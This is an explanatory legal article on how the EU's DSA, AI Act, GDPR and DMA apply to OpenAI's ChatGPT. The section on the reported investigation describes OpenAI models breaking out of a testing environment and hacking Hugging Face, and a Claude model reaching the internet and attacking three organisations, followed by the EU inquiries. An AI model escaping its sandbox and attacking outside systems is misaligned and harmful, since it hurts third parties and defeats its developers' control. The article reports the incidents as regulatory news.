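| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026; the ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
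| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for "high-risk" AI systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and elections |

ChatGPT was on the market well before August 2026, so OpenAI had until 2 December to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. That duty took effect only days ago, and the DSA's duties for very large online search engines will follow about a month later.

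### When the DSA can stand in for the AI Act

The legislators wanted to spare companies from doing the same risk assessment twice. The DSA's risk management rules already cover models embedded in designated platforms and search engines. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, companies should therefore be presumed to have met that Act's "corresponding obligations" for these models, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified".

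OpenAI will probably gain little from this presumption. It covers only "corresponding" obligations, and the DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties to publish a summary of training content, adopt a copyright policy or protect the model from theft. The presumption could help mainly with the duties to assess and reduce risks.

Even there, OpenAI would have to keep testing its models under the AI Act, because it could not rule out risks that the DSA does not cover without looking for them. It also supplies models through the API to companies that have no top-tier duties under the DSA. Recital 118 applies only "to the extent that" a model is embedded in a designated service, so OpenAI would have to assess the model for those companies' uses anyway.

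The presumption is also weak because it appears only in a recital, and a recital cannot override an article. The legislators wrote a presumption for companies that comply with European standards into Article 55 itself, but they did not do the same for the DSA.

The presumption would also complicate OpenAI's position in the dispute over the scope of its designation. If the company persuaded the Commission that the DSA covers only ChatGPT's search feature, it could hardly claim that its DSA assessment addressed the model's risks in ordinary conversations.

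The 2026 amendments take a similar approach to AI systems. When a system is itself a designated search engine, as ChatGPT is, the Commission should first review the company's DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audit. The staff reviewing these can ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

### One wrong answer under both laws

Suppose that on the day of a Dutch election, ChatGPT tells people that polling stations close an hour earlier than they do. Some people who finish work late then go home without voting because they think the polls have closed.

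The DSA requires OpenAI to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" such risks, as quoted by Pinsent Masons. Wrong information about voting is a foreseeable threat to elections, so it belongs in the yearly risk assessment. To prove a breach, the Commission would need more than one wrong closing time. It would have to show that OpenAI had not assessed the risk properly or had chosen inadequate measures, for instance because it had never tested ChatGPT on Dutch voting rules.

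The AI Act's model rules don't fit this mistake well. Even a very simple chatbot can give the wrong closing time, so the risk is hardly "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a political group used ChatGPT to write thousands of messages, each adapted to its reader, to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, that would look much more like the harmful manipulation that OpenAI has to assess under the code of practice.

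Article 50 of the AI Act would not help with false answers either, because it requires OpenAI to tell people that an AI wrote the answer but does not require the answer to be true.

| | DSA | AI Act rules on models | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI must do | Assess and reduce foreseeable harm to elections | Assess and reduce risks specific to advanced models | Disclose that users are dealing with an AI and mark its output |
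| Main record | Yearly risk assessment, which an outside auditor checks | Model report under the code of practice | No equivalent report |
| Who can act | The Commission | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
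| Whether it covers the wrong closing time | Yes, at least if ChatGPT searched the web | Probably not, unless someone used the model to deceive voters | No |

Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum under the AI Act would be about $390 million, half the DSA's.

The AI Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence how people vote. These rules probably would not apply to ChatGPT, because a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider says in the instructions, marketing and technical documents, and OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as a campaign tool. A political party that built a canvassing chatbot on OpenAI's model would find it harder to argue that its system was not intended to influence votes.

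The model report and the DSA assessment overlap most on deliberate manipulation. For both, OpenAI would need to know how easily people can make the model write deceptive political messages, in which languages, and whether its safeguards stop them. It could run one set of tests and use the results in both. But the model report has to cover the model's capabilities when OpenAI releases it, while the DSA assessment has to consider what happens once millions of people use it with search, memory and ads. A good model report would therefore help with the DSA assessment but could not replace it.

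Neither the DSA nor the AI Act clearly covers an unintentional error in an answer that ChatGPT gives without searching, such as the wrong closing time for Dutch polling stations. If the designation extends only to search, the DSA assessment could leave out such an error, and the AI Act's rules for models probably wouldn't cover it either. The same gap exists if a small company builds a local news chatbot on OpenAI's model. The company has too few users for the DSA's top tier, and OpenAI's duties under the AI Act concern the model's advanced capabilities, not its knowledge of polling hours.

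The person who missed the vote would also get little from the DSA or the AI Act. Both let people complain to regulators, but any fine goes to the public budget. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation under EU and national law for damage caused by a breach, but a voter would first have to prove the breach and then put a value on the lost vote.

### The Commission's powers since August

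Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market. This last power is much easier to use than the DSA's temporary block, which requires a serious crime and a court order.

The Commission also supervises ChatGPT as an AI system. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the model. This already covered ChatGPT before it was designated under the DSA. The designation gives the AI Office a second ground for supervising ChatGPT, which matters in practice only because it has none of the first ground's exceptions, such as those for certain systems in critical infrastructure and the courts.

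For AI systems, the procedure closely resembles the DSA's, including the ceiling on periodic penalties, but the AI Office can also charge a company for the cost of investigating a breach. Fines for most breaches have the same 3% ceiling as for models, but the provider of a banned system can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission therefore enforces both laws, but according to the amending regulation, it may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If DSA investigators found an email about poor testing of a new model, the AI Office could not add it to its own file without OpenAI's agreement. It would presumably have to request the email from OpenAI under the AI Act.

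The maximum fines under the AI Act and the DSA add up to 9% of turnover, but the Commission must respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence, and take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. EU case law does not rule out two proceedings over the same facts if the laws have different aims and the authorities coordinate. The Commission could perhaps fine OpenAI under the AI Act for poor testing of the model and under the DSA for ignoring the results when it designed ChatGPT. Fining the company twice for leaving out the same test would be much harder to justify.

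### The reported investigation of OpenAI

The first known use of the AI Act powers against OpenAI concerns a security incident unrelated to search. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

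In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the office had found that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

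On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open the same month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there was therefore no formal case or finding against OpenAI.

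Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers what it was doing.

The Commission could make two arguments in response. First, Article 55(1) requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if the law did not cover anything that happened before release. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Second, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that hacks another company is acting in the real world. This argument looks weaker because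 OpenAI did not set out to test the model there.

The European Commission would have an easier case if the models involved were already on sale, because the exclusion would then be much harder to invoke. Its case is also helped by its guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), under which companies must consider a model's autonomy, and how agents use the model, when they manage systemic risks.

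A decision against OpenAI would not change ChatGPT's status under the DSA. The DSA would be the wrong law for these incidents because it deals with risks from a service that people use, and the agents were in internal tests. Still, the outcome could affect future versions of ChatGPT. If the AI Act covers testing before release, OpenAI may have to strengthen its testing environments before it can finish its next model.

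### Personal data in chats

The GDPR applies to personal data in ChatGPT regardless of the DSA and the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the AI Act explicitly leaves the GDPR in place. OpenAI therefore needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, must explain those uses and must respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. Its lead regulator for most cross-border matters is the Irish Data Protection Commission, which is separate from Coimisiún na Meán. The maximum GDPR fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

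National data protection authorities acted against ChatGPT long before the DSA designation. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU, Italy's authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

Lorente and Gardhouse explain that OpenAI's terms let it use prompts and ChatGPT's answers to develop its services unless users opt out. They infer that OpenAI keeps conversations for a significant period if it uses them for training. OpenAI can delete a stored conversation fairly easily, but removing what a model has learned from it is much harder, because training mixes information from many sources into the same parameters.

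Users also tell ChatGPT about other people. If a man asks how to support his sister through depression and gives her name, OpenAI receives health data about someone who may never have used the service. He can opt out of training, but she cannot change his settings and may not know the conversation exists. She has rights under the GDPR but would struggle to use them.

Data protection law can also hinder tests that other laws encourage. To find out whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their ethnicity or health, OpenAI might need data on those characteristics. Article 4a of the amended AI Act allows the use of such data in exceptional cases. The company must show that artificial or anonymous data would not work, protect the data strictly and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The article does not require OpenAI to run such tests, but the DSA's duty to assess discrimination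 gives it a reason to do so.

### Whether OpenAI could become a "gatekeeper"

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes competition rules on "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The DSA designation does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, but Vermeulen and Lemoine write that gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched". The DMA has no category for generative AI, but it covers search engines, and the Commission has now decided that ChatGPT is a search engine under the DSA.

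They also warn that the DMA's test is heavier. A company has to have a significant impact on the EU market, be an important gateway for businesses and hold an entrenched position. The DMA presumes all of this if the company meets three sets of figures:

- a market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year, or turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three, with the service available in at least three member states
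- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- the same numbers of users in each of the last three financial years

OpenAI easily meets the first condition, since investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. ChatGPT search also has enough monthly users. The DMA counts companies as business users of a search engine if their websites are in its index. OpenAI might be able to contest its number of business users, because ChatGPT relies partly on outside search providers. However, a service that draws on the whole web is unlikely to have fewer than 10,000.

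The three-year condition is the main obstacle. ChatGPT search started only in October 2024, and 2025 was probably the first year in which it averaged more than 45 million users. The presumption could therefore apply in early 2028 at the earliest. The Commission could act earlier after a market investigation, but it would have to prove OpenAI's position with other evidence.

For now, OpenAI is more likely to benefit from the DMA. Google is a gatekeeper for search and must offer rival search engines data on what people search for and which results they click, with personal data anonymised. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must do this and had until 27 July to adopt a binding decision, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes Google to share search data access under new digital rules*. If ChatGPT qualifies under the decision, which was adopted that month,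 OpenAI could use the data to improve ChatGPT's choice of sources, particularly in smaller languages where it has fewer searches of its own to learn from.

If OpenAI became a gatekeeper for search, it would have to share the same kinds of data with its rivals. That could be harder for OpenAI than for Google, because prompts are longer and more personal than search queries, and removing a name from a prompt about a divorce may not be enough to make it anonymous.
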